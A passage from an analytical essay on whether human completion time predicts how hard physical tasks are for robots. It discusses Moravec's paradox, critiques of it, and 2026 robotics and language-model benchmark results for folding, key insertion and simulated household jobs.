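Mistakes in folding laundry, however, are almost never permanent. A person who botches a fold can shake the shirt out and start again, and so can a robot. This may be why robots are further along with laundry than its complexity suggests. Rivière and Denain counted folding among the household tasks closest to real use in February 2026, when robots were already folding towels commercially. But Fung wrote in October 2026 that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, and that folding clothes of varied shapes and materials was still a challenge.

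Sometimes a robot's gripper prevents it from doing a task, however much the robot is trained. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company, which builds robot foundation models, took on a set of everyday challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson. One was to turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hang it up. The company did not attempt this one because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

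### Inserting a key or a cable

To use a key, a person picks it up, turns it around in their fingers, finds the keyhole, pushes the key in and twists it. Physical Intelligence singles out turning the key around as difficult for its robots, which had to do it with their grippers and without putting the key down.

The keyhole then leaves little room for error in position or angle. If a straight peg has a total clearance of c in a hole of depth L, it can tilt by about c/L radians before it touches both sides. With 0.4 mm of clearance and a depth of 20 mm, that is 0.02 radians, or just over one degree. If it tilts further, it can jam, and pushing harder may wedge it more tightly. A person who feels this resistance eases off and wiggles the key.

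The robot's view gets worse as the key gets closer to the lock, because the gripper and the key block the keyhole, and nothing outside the lock shows what is happening inside. After a missed attempt, the robot can usually just try again, but if it pushes or twists too hard, it can snap the key or bend the pins of a plug.

Despite all this, a robot may not need to sense force. Holson says in a Scientific American interview, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter with only cameras, though he had expected both tasks to require force sensing. The robots learned from demonstrations, in which a person teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times. So even experts' lists of what a task requires are partly guesswork. But Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking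 at the keyhole. A person with an unfamiliar lock has to look, which suggests that the robot had learned those particular locks.

Flexible cables are also hard for robots to plug in. Pushing on the cable just bends it, so the robot has to grip the plug itself to control it well, and the rest of the cable still sags, twists and pulls the plug out of line. Inside a computer case, the gripper has little space and the socket is hardly visible. Rivière and Denain found that no robot had attempted the full job of connecting cables inside a PC case as of February 2026.

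Engineers can make insertion easier by changing the parts. Sprovieri recommends features such as a chamfer, a sloped edge that guides the part into the hole. A chamfer that widens the target from 1 mm to 4 mm lowers Fitts's index of difficulty by two bits, which saves a person 0.2 seconds with the constants used earlier. A robot may be unable to insert the part without the chamfer.

### How much work a short time hides

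These cases suggest an argument against using human completion time as a measure for robots. The time reflects how hard a task is for someone who has a very capable hand and has practised since infancy. Practice shortens the time, but the hand and brain still have to solve the same problem. A machine without that hand or that practice has to solve the whole problem, and a person's time of three seconds doesn't show how hard that is.

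evjang's blog post has a vivid example, a video of its author opening a package of dates. It lasts 36 seconds. Going through it frame by frame, evjang counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills, including judging how much force the packaging would take, adjusting a grip that slipped, and improvising a way to pry the seal open with the thumb knuckles. None of them had been noticeable at the time. It wasn't even clear how many separate grasps the video contained, so evjang put the question to readers as a poll.

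Some of this work adds no time because people do it while doing something else. Whitney (2004), in a lecture on assembly at MIT, noted that human workers can move, flip and inspect a part at the same time. MTM planners similarly distinguish motions that a worker can easily combine from those that need their own time. A robot that has to do the combined actions one after another needs more sequential steps than a reader would infer from the human time.

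Practice also shortens human times on software tasks. METR timed experienced professionals who had been reading for decades, yet human time works reasonably well as a measure of difficulty there. Earlier practice makes human time a poor measure only if the machine has no equivalent. Language models could learn to read from text, whereas robots have had far less material for learning to handle objects.

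Teleoperation can partly show how much of the hidden ability is in the hand and how much is in the brain that controls it. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to use a key from people who were steering the same crude grippers, so the task was possible with that hardware. Before training, the robots lacked the operators' skill. With the dress shirt, the hardware was the obstacle, since even a skilled operator couldn't have fitted the gripper into the sleeve.

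But many brief physical tasks are easy for machines as well. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Rivière and Denain also report that the battery maker CATL has humanoid robots plugging connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, at human speed according to the company. In 2026 the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Fung attributes the sprint to a predictable track and a finish line that doesn't change shape.

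Vulcan and CATL's robots have a similar advantage, because they work in places that engineers can arrange around them, which solves part of the hidden problem in advance. A short human time therefore doesn't show whether a task is easy or hard for a robot. For example, picking up a book in a warehouse and fitting a key into an unfamiliar lock both take a person a couple of seconds.

The effect on the slope depends on how practice shortens human times. If it shortened every act by the same factor, longer handling would still be harder, and physical tasks would be offset from software tasks. If it shortens the hard acts most, a difficult insertion and an easy one end up less than two seconds apart, and a short walk takes longer than that difference, so the slope would be weak. The MTM tables look more like the second case, though they contain no beginners' times to compare. The slope would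 reverse only if robots generally did worst at whatever people do fastest, and Vulcan is a counterexample.

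## Moravec's paradox and the dispute over it

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is popularly understood as the idea that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. If that were true, human completion time would tend to rank physical tasks in reverse order of their difficulty for machines. Moravec's own claim does less to undermine completion time as a measure. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible.

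### An offset, not a reversal

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traces the observation to the early 1970s, when research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only had to reason performed about as well and as fast as first-year college students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

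Moravec also estimated the size of the gap. By his figures, an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. These differences between domains, though enormous, don't imply that within a domain the tasks that are harder for people are easier for computers. Multiplying twenty-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two-digit numbers for both people and computers, and a cluttered shelf is harder for both to search than a nearly empty one.

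Moravec's paradox appears when someone pools tasks from different domains. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computing power floods the landscape from the bottom up. Across domains, machines match people last at the things people do best, even if the tasks that are harder for people within each domain are also harder for machines.

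The 1998 article also hints at a different problem, which is that within perception, human time may barely increase with the computing power a task needs. Moravec lists the requirements of several vision tasks in millions of instructions per second (MIPS): 1 to track a white line, 10 to follow a gray patch, 100 to follow a road, 1,000 for a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 to find objects in clutter. A person does all of these without noticeable effort, so human time would hardly distinguish them.

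### From skill to minutes

Moravec's argument is about skill and computing power. He mentions times only as illustrations, such as the hours robots needed to handle a few blocks, or the several years William Shanks spent calculating 707 digits of pi by hand. Linking the paradox to human completion time therefore requires a separate argument.

Suppose an act requires an amount of computation W, and the human brain does that kind of computation at a rate r. The act then takes a person

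t = W / r

The amount of computation a person does per second differs between domains. Moravec's 1998 estimates put the retina alone at about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions per second, and a person's general calculating ability at less than one instruction per second. By these estimates, a second of looking involves at least a billion times as much computation as a second of arithmetic on paper. Moravec's later article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes tens of billions of neurons being used to process a single digit a second.

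As with practice, the important question is whether evolution has sped up the more demanding acts the most. If r is proportional to Wᵃ, then t is proportional to W¹⁻ᵃ, and an act that needs 100 times as much computation as another in the same domain takes 100¹⁻ᵃ times as long.

- If a = 0, the more demanding act takes a person 100 times as long, so length ranks the two well and the only problem is an offset between domains.
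- If a = 0.9, it takes only 1.6 times as long, which gives a weak slope.
- If a = 1.1, it takes 37% less time, which is a reversal.

This is a toy model, and Moravec's figures don't determine the value of a because they compare whole domains. The model also treats computation as difficulty. Moravec notes that a 10-MIPS computer could find objects in clutter in about an hour, which is slow but would count as a success in a time-horizon measurement unless the task had a deadline. At best, the model covers seeing and controlling the hand, not walking or waiting.

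### Evolution, variation and data

Moravec starts from the premise that natural selection keeps improving whatever helps animals survive. Seeing and moving have mattered for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain should therefore be very efficient at the older skills and clumsy at abstract thought. To match people, a machine needs far more computing power for the older skills, which people fail to notice because everyone has them.

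The age of a skill can't fully explain how hard it is to automate, though. In the Epoch AI essay *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. A lack of computing power doesn't seem to fully explain the difficulty either. In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and expected home computers to reach that before 2030. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to a single H100, a chip that AI companies already use in large numbers. The hardware therefore arrived roughly when Moravec expected, but robots still lack human dexterity.

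Erdil's refinement has four steps:

1. *The genome is too small to contain the skills.* It holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes to record, 250,000 times as much. Evolution can have shaped only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. Each person has to learn the rest.
2. *The brain must learn some things more efficiently than AI does.* By the age of 30, a brain has done the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation in training and far more data, yet people still beat them at some tasks.
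3. *Those tasks are the ones that selection pressed hardest on.* They have to be both old and valuable for survival or reproduction. Perception and movement are both. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it, and advanced reasoning is too recent.
4. *Strong selection leaves little variation between people.* People judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical one. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup about equally well, so it looks easy, while chess looks hard.

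The first step corrects a claim in *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that a billion years of experience is encoded in the brain's sensory and motor regions. Moravec had noticed the problem by 1998, when he remarked that people have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome. The third step is the weakest. It requires that much better designs for seeing and moving were available for evolution to find, and Erdil's main reason to think so is that current AI is poor at some of these tasks. This comes close to assuming what the theory is supposed to explain, and Erdil concedes that the evidence isn't decisive.

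If adults hardly differ at picking up cups, as the fourth step implies, their completion times will agree closely. METR's contractors, by contrast, took up to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same coding issues. Human completion time would therefore look much more reliable for the cup task, but that consistency would not show how hard the task is for a robot.

Physical Intelligence emphasizes data instead. Models get good at tasks that have many examples in their training data, and language models learned from text that people had posted online. Nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and couldn't put it into words. On this view, machines lack physical skill largely because the web has hardly any examples of it. Evolution contributes only indirectly, by making the skill so automatic that people can't describe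 it.

The company has some evidence for this. When it attempted Benjie Holson's everyday challenges, most tasks required less than nine hours of new data, but a vision-language model without the earlier robot training could not do any of them. This shows that robot data help a great deal, but not that a lack of data is the only obstacle. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) also blames the hardware, which more video will not fix. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and two dozen ways to bend. Some robot hands bend in even more ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but as of September 2026 none of those sensors could withstand heavy use.

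### Narayanan's objection

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from no later than February 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no one has ever tested the paradox, so attempts to explain it are explaining something nobody has established. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. It is hard to decide which tasks belong in the sample.

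Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve them routinely, and no one writes papers about them. Other tasks are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or identifying hit songs, and serious researchers mostly stay away from them. Tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other attract the attention. Playing soccer is easy for people but hard for AI, which makes it a good research challenge. Searching the web is hard for people but easy for AI, which makes it a good product. Anyone who looks only at these last two groups will see a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI.

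The effect can be large enough to reverse the sign of the correlation between human and machine difficulty. Suppose a fair sample contains 300 tasks that are easy for both, 300 that are hard for both, 100 that are easy only for people and 100 that are easy only for machines. The correlation is then +0.5. If researchers discuss all 200 mismatched tasks but only ten from each of the matched groups, the correlation among the discussed tasks is −0.82.

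Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict which tasks will be easy for AI. The AI pioneer Allen Newell (1983) made a related complaint before *Mind Children* appeared. He called it a myth that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition hard, and traced the myth to a split between two research communities. One worked on problem-solving and the other on pattern recognition, and each chose tasks that suited its methods.

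The selection can also happen in memory, independently of research agendas, through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People are more likely to remember a chess computer that can't pick up its own pieces than a computer that adds single digits as easily as a child does, or one that struggles with a route-planning problem that also defeats people. This version of the objection supports a milder conclusion than the opposite of the slogan, namely that human ease is a poor guide to machine ease in either direction.

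Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on abilities that animal brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without them. The programs that impressed Moravec, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, worked in closed worlds with fixed rules and failed outside them. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which proponents of the paradox themselves consider hard for AI.

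Computer vision was long a favorite example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning sharply improved object recognition after 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning predate Moravec's book. Narayanan thinks robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and considers it false comfort to assume that physical jobs are safe because robotics is hard.

### How much survives

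The selection argument defeats the slogan, because a negative correlation among famous examples is not evidence of a reversal across tasks in general, and no one seems to have better evidence for one. But it does less to support using human completion time as a common scale for physical and software tasks. If robots fail at three-second grasps while software agents complete hour-long tasks, a minute of human time does not represent the same difficulty in both domains, regardless of how researchers chose the tasks.

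A few striking examples can't show whether the failure is an offset or a weak slope, though. Narayanan's complaint applies here, because a list of challenges that roboticists picked for being easy for people and hard for robots will contain hardly any tasks that are easy for both.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to a time scale. METR computes human completion time from successful attempts, so the scale excludes tasks that no person can do, such as reliably predicting stock prices. It does include long, difficult tasks that people can complete, and among these, software tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI.

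Vision is a good argument that the gap isn't permanent, but the gap still lasted about sixty years. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but only matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph in the 2010s. Vision also remains partly an example of the gap. In September 2026, Newman still counted picking out an object in a crowded scene, and seeing where to grasp it, among the unsolved problems of robotics. METR blames poor perception for part of the gap between computer use and other software tasks.

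Narayanan also stated that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still very much unsolved. This part of the case has held up less well, because general skepticism about machine reasoning is hard to maintain when models finish software work that takes a person a week. Narayanan's narrower suggestion, that AI may struggle where it lacks quick, accurate feedback, holds up better, since METR's researchers found every AI-designed evaluation useless.

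Erdil's position is more useful for a scale based on human completion time than either accepting or rejecting Moravec's paradox. Erdil believes that brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles, so tasks that are hard for one should tend to be hard for the other. On this view, natural selection hides the relationship by making people unusually good at some things. If this is right, the relationship should reappear among skills that were under about equal selection pressure, and human completion time could still rank tasks within such a group, with an offset between groups.

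To correct for selection, Erdil suggests looking at how much people vary at a task after equal training, and expects AI to take over sooner where the best are further ahead of the typical person. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) combined this variation with three other factors (data abundance, tacit knowledge and the brain's efficiency advantage) to score more than 19,000 job tasks. Management, science and engineering came out as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. This ranking fits the paradox but doesn't test it, because language models assigned the scores and nobody measured how well any machine did the tasks. The instructions to the models also gave plumbing repair as an example of a task that deserves the lowest score on one of the four factors.

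### What should happen as robot data accumulate

The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply for the next few years. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, describes how far behind robotics started. Goldberg explains in *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that the words and images used to train a large vision-language model amount to roughly 100,000 years when converted into time. One of Goldberg's remedies is to collect data from robots already doing commercial work.

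The gap in training data is narrowing. The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) announced in July that it had trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of manipulation, recorded without robots in more than 1,700 settings, plus a smaller amount of robot data. The model's error in predicting recorded movements fell steadily as data and model size grew, but this error does not measure whether a robot can finish a task. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours of first-person video of people, or about 170 years of waking life. That is still less than a five-hundredth of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

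If scarce data are the main obstacle, as Physical Intelligence holds, the offset should shrink quickly as recordings accumulate, especially for the acts they cover best. The remaining failures would mostly involve what the recordings miss, probably including grip force, because video shows how a hand moves but not how hard it squeezes. For well-covered acts, human completion time might then rank tasks about as well as it does in software, because the number of steps would again separate harder tasks from easier ones.

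On Erdil's account the gap should also shrink, but more slowly, because a machine with worse learning methods needs much more experience than a person to reach the same skill. Dyna's million hours of video already contain more than five times the waking experience of a 30-year-old, but language models have trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of experience. If robots need a similar surplus, they will need far more than a million hours, and delicate handling should be among the last things to improve. The comparison is imperfect because watching someone tie a knot is not the same as tying one.

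Moravec's original explanation gives data a smaller role. By 1998 he expected robots to learn from examples on large computers and then share the results, but he attributed machines' progress to growing computing power. On that view, more recordings without more computation should help only a little. And if Newman is right about hands, some tasks that depend on touch would remain hard for robots even with plentiful data, however long those tasks take a person.

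It is too early to say which of these is happening. Four months after Dyna's announcement, DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks for robots. A more direct test would train robots on equal amounts of data for an ancient skill, such as grasping, and a recent one, such as typing. If only data matter, robots should learn both about equally well, but if evolution matters, they should lag further behind people at grasping. Even this test is flawed, because typing relies on fingers that evolved long before it, much as Narayanan argues about reasoning.

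## Robot results set beside human times

To test properly whether human completion time measures difficulty in robotics, researchers would time people on tasks of many lengths, run one robot on the same tasks many times, and report its success rate on each. Robotics companies and laboratories rarely publish all of this. Most give success rates without human times, and some say how many times slower than a person their robot was. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a large household benchmark, records how long people took to steer a robot through each task, which may be much longer than they would have needed with their own hands. The results from 2026 are still informative, but they are more useful for identifying offsets than for measuring slopes.

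### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

The widest survey is the review that Rivière and Denain wrote for the research organization Epoch AI in February 2026. They chose 14 tasks from industry, homes and navigation, looked for the best robot at each one, whatever its shape, and judged its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They then placed each task at one of five stages:

- *Early research:* robots had managed only fragments of the task.
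- *Significant limits in lab:* individual skills worked, but under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab:* most of the required skills worked fairly reliably in controlled settings.
- *Pilot deployment:* robots were doing the job in the real world on a limited scale.
- *Production deployment:* robots were doing it commercially and had proved their economic value.

Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain did not publish the human times. The human times below are rough guesses for a practised person, accurate enough only to rank the tasks.

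| Task | Human time (guess) | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place one item | seconds | Production |
| Handle one package on a conveyor | seconds | Validated in lab |
| Insert a key or other small object | seconds | Significant limits |
| Fold one garment | half a minute | Validated in lab |
| Water the plants | 5 minutes | Significant limits |
| Take out the trash | 5 minutes | Significant limits |
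| Transport a person through a building | 5 minutes | Pilot |
| Connect the cables in a PC case | 10 minutes | Significant limits |
| Tidy a bedroom | 10 minutes | Validated in lab |
| Deliver food to a customer | 10 minutes | Pilot |
| Clean a kitchen | 30 minutes | Significant limits |
| Cook a simple meal | 30 minutes | Early research |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | an hour | Early research |
| Inspect a pipe or cable underwater | an hour | Production |

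Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and ranges from −1, when one is the reverse of the other, to +1, when they are identical. For the 11 object-handling tasks, the correlation between human time and readiness is −0.70, so tasks that take a person longer tended to be further from real use, much as in software. Adding the three navigation tasks weakens the correlation to −0.28. Delivering a meal takes a person about as long as connecting the cables in a PC, but robots were already delivering meals to paying customers when none had attempted the full cable job. This would make sense if robots were generally closer to real use in navigation than in handling tasks that take a person the same time.

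The figure of −0.70 for handling is less reliable than its size suggests. It depends mostly on picking up an item, cooking and assembling furniture, and without those three tasks it weakens to −0.29. With all the tasks included, timing a ten-minute pile of laundry instead of one garment changes it to −0.61.

The stages also depend on how strictly Rivière and Denain defined each task. A laundry robot was allowed to take ten times as long as a person, but a furniture robot was allowed only four times as long and had to assemble a model it had never trained on. A cooking robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Some of the longest tasks had the hardest conditions, which may explain part of the correlation.

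Human time doesn't separate the shortest tasks by difficulty. Picking up an item, turning over a package and inserting a key each take a person a few seconds, yet robots were at a different stage on each task. Human time also poorly predicts how long a robot will take. Robots took about 2.5 times as long as a person to make a sandwich, about five times as long to use a key, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

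### Grasping and folding since February

Robots could grasp objects dependably in warehouses at the start of 2026. The roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such deployments above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. But Newman still listed grasping in crowded scenes as an unsolved problem in September. A person takes about a second for either kind of grasp.

Connector insertion shows a similar mismatch. In one laboratory test, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector, including USB and HDMI, with a 100% success rate, but it needed 27 seconds for each. A time horizon would count each insertion as a success on a task that takes a person a few seconds. It would not reflect the robot's slowness or how much harder flexible cables are.

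The data on folding are better. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of the time on jeans, so the odds of success fell from 19:1 to 3:1. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula would produce that drop only if jeans took a person more than eight times as long to fold as a T-shirt. Jeans plainly don't take that long, so something other than human completion time makes them hard for the robot, perhaps the thick, stiff cloth.

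A much larger test came in July from Sunday, an American company that makes a household robot called Memo. According to Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments without help, a success rate of 99.1%. The rooms were new to the robot, and the company collected no data on the homes or garments beforehand. Sunday's own annotators graded the videos.

The robot Memo took a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds per garment. The median ranged from 1 minute 14 seconds for shorts to 2 minutes 44 seconds for thin long-sleeved tops. Sunday compared the quality of Memo's folds with a person's but did not give the person's times.

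Human times would not have helped much here, because Memo failed only seven times, on three T-shirts, two pairs of leggings, one pair of pants and one blouse. It never failed on shorts, its fastest garment, or on long-sleeved tops, its slowest. Across the nine garment types, the rank correlation between the robot's median time and its success rate is +0.16, which is uninformative with so few failures. The slope of success against time is very hard to estimate when a system almost always succeeds and all the tasks are of similar length.

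In a more revealing experiment on training data, the company Sunday gave models different amounts of general training, followed by the same final training, and then tested each model in familiar and unfamiliar settings. Each success rate came from 50 attempts. The model with no general training succeeded in 96% of attempts in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. The model with the full general training succeeded every time in both.

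A person needs about the same time to fold a shirt in a strange bedroom as in their own. Under METR's formula with a slope of 0.6, a task would have to be about 300 times as long for length alone to lower success from 96% to 14%. Human completion time is a property of the task, so it can't capture the effect of familiarity, which depends on what the robot has seen before.

In the autumn, Sunday moved from tests to ordinary use. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports the company's figures for a trial in 20 homes that were new to Memo. Over several weeks, the robot handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions. It worked without teleoperation for 99.8% of the task time and had no hardware failures. When people stepped in, it was for less than three minutes on average.

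The 99.8% is a share of time, so it does not show how many garments Memo folded well, but it can be used to estimate roughly how often people had to help. If each garment took 2 minutes and 19 seconds, the average from July, the trial involved about 72 hours of folding, and 0.2% of that is just under nine minutes. That is enough time for three or more interventions of less than three minutes each, or very roughly one for every 600 garments. If the company's figures are right, this is a remarkable result for folding cloth in strangers' homes.

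The result is still about short tasks. A person might take seven or eight minutes to fold the 15 or so garments in an average session, but under METR's rule for repeated tasks, each garment counts as a separate half-minute task, which Memo did 1,860 times. Treating the whole pile as one task would make the task longer and the success rate lower. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would get through 15 garments without a failed fold 87% of the time.

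Memo is also slow for reasons that can't be inferred from human times. Sunday trains the robot to move at half a person's natural pace for most tasks, partly for safety. At that pace, a fold that takes a person half a minute would take one minute, but Memo took more than two. The remaining time presumably goes on extra movements, pauses and second attempts.

Robots come closer to human speed when the items are uniform. DeGeurin reported in December that a robot from the French company Gobano had folded white towels in an industrial laundry at 68% of a human worker's rate, taking about 1.5 times as long, with a success rate of 99.5% by the company's count. In February, robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure took about five times as long as a person to fold towels, although Dyna Robotics had already reached roughly 60% of human speed on napkins during a 24-hour run.

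### How well experts ranked the tasks

If human time is an unreliable guide to which tasks are hard for robots, roboticists' judgement might be a better one. Benjie Holson's everyday challenges, which Physical Intelligence calls the Robot Olympics, are a small test of this. In September 2025, Holson published 15 tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task in order of expected difficulty.

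Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two and silver and gold ones over the next six months, with the most difficult taking a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed most of the tasks in about three months. The magazine counts 11 of the 15, apparently including an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence does not count the orange, because using the tool broke the rules.

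These first solutions were unreliable. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. The company's baseline without robot pretraining averaged 9% progress and completed none of the tasks, so ranking them by minutes or medals could not have predicted which ones it would complete. How difficult a task is for a robot therefore depends on the model controlling it.

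Holson's order of difficulty was also questionable. In the tool-use event, the bronze task was to clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels, the silver was to make a peanut butter sandwich, and the gold was to use a key. Physical Intelligence thought the sandwich was harder than the key, because the robot had to scoop the peanut butter, spread it delicately and finish the sandwich.

Human time would match the company's judgement that the sandwich is harder than the key, since a sandwich takes a person a minute or two and a key only a few seconds. But it would also rank the window as harder than the key, and Holson considered the window the easiest of the three. Success rates for each task would help settle who was right, but the 52% is an average over all the tasks.

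In two other events, the robot's hardware affected the results more than the task's grade did. The gold task in the laundry event was an inside-out dress shirt, whose sleeves were too narrow for the gripper. The gold task in the fingertip event was to peel an orange, which the gripper could not do unaided. The silver task in that event was to pick up after a dog with a plastic bag. Physical Intelligence called this extremely hard because the robot had to separate the edges of the bag and pull it over its gripper, a step that takes a person a few seconds.

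The key and peanut butter tasks showed Holson's largest mistake, which was expecting robots to need a sense of force. He now thinks a wrist camera close to the fingers lets a robot judge force from how things deform. For example, a robot spreading peanut butter can see the knife bend and the bread squash.

The results led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But he warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robots fail. Sunday's home trial is early evidence that a company can overcome this problem for one chore.

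### Language models in simulated bodies

By late 2026, researchers were also testing whether general language models could control robots directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, previewed a benchmark with physical robot arms in October and one with a simulated humanoid in November. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the simulated benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim. Each model controls a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

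Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and most played a full melody on a toy piano in most episodes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and was perfect on the piano, on adding numbers with an abacus, and on fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in the models' 90 combined attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

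Artificial Analysis gives no human times in its results. A person would probably need about five seconds to put one dish in a rack, and somewhat longer to play a melody or work out a sum on an abacus. Ranked by human time, racking a dish would be among the easiest tasks, but it was among the hardest for these models.

These results are weak evidence of a reversal. All ten tasks are short, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed the conveyor task, which also takes a person only a few seconds. A weak slope fits the results at least as well. Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, with 40 successes from walking and the three tasks it did perfectly, and 21 from the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. The tasks seem to divide by the kind of contact involved. Pressing keys and sliding beads require accurate pointing, whereas handling a dish or a heap of clothes requires a secure grip.

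The dishwasher result applies to language models that had to write their own control code after five practice episodes, not to robots in general. In February, Figure's humanoid was already loading and unloading glasses, bowls and plates, roughly 40% slower than a person, using a policy trained for such work.

Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark that opened to the public on 28 November 2026, can be used to compare results with and without a body while human time stays the same. The researchers rebuilt real workplaces in simulation and set complete jobs, such as making milk tea, preparing coffee and scanning goods at a checkout. They told the models what to deliver but not how. *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Sina Tech (新浪科技), gives the first results, for nine models and 16 jobs.

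In one version of the test, the model moves two free-floating grippers and a camera, without having to control arms or wheels. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs this way, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In the other version, the model does the same jobs with a simulated two-armed mobile robot, whose joints limit how it can reach, and none of the nine models completed any job.

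A latte takes a barista the same few minutes in both versions, so task length can't explain why Fable 5.2 went from completing five jobs to none. The drop must come from having to control a body. Each model tried each job only once, and a model with a true success rate of 17% would still fail all 16 jobs about one time in twenty. But the nine models failed all 144 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. This is the clearest evidence that controlling a body creates an offset, at least for language models not specially trained to do it.

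On the same benchmark, the models did worse on whole jobs than on single steps. The researchers tested 80 steps separately, setting each one up as if every earlier step had gone right. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these steps but only two whole jobs. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen4-Max each completed more than a fifth of the steps but no whole jobs. In a whole job, each step starts from whatever the previous one left behind, so coffee the robot hasn't pressed firmly enough can spoil the drink several steps later.

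The chain model is roughly right. Eighty steps across 16 jobs would average five steps per job. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 48.75% chance at each step, it would complete 2.8% of jobs, or about 0.4 of the 16. It completed two, perhaps because the steps it could do were concentrated in a few jobs. Length predicts difficulty here, but almost by construction, because a whole job can't be easier than all of its parts. To measure a slope, researchers would have to compare different jobs of different lengths.

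Because these results came from simulation, the researchers also tested three simpler tasks on a real two-armed robot: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a garbage bag. The control programs, which GPT-6 Astra had written and refined in simulation, succeeded 85.6% of the time overall on the real robot. Each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. The simulator therefore seems reasonably accurate for short tasks, although small errors could add up over a whole job.

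### Task lengths with a person at the controls

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, hosted by Stanford, comes closest to a proper test of human time as a measure of difficulty. The 2026 edition has 100 simulated household tasks, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an account of one entry. People demonstrated each task 200 times, for a total of about 1,950 hours across all tasks. A robot policy's score on a task is the fraction of the task's goal conditions it meets.

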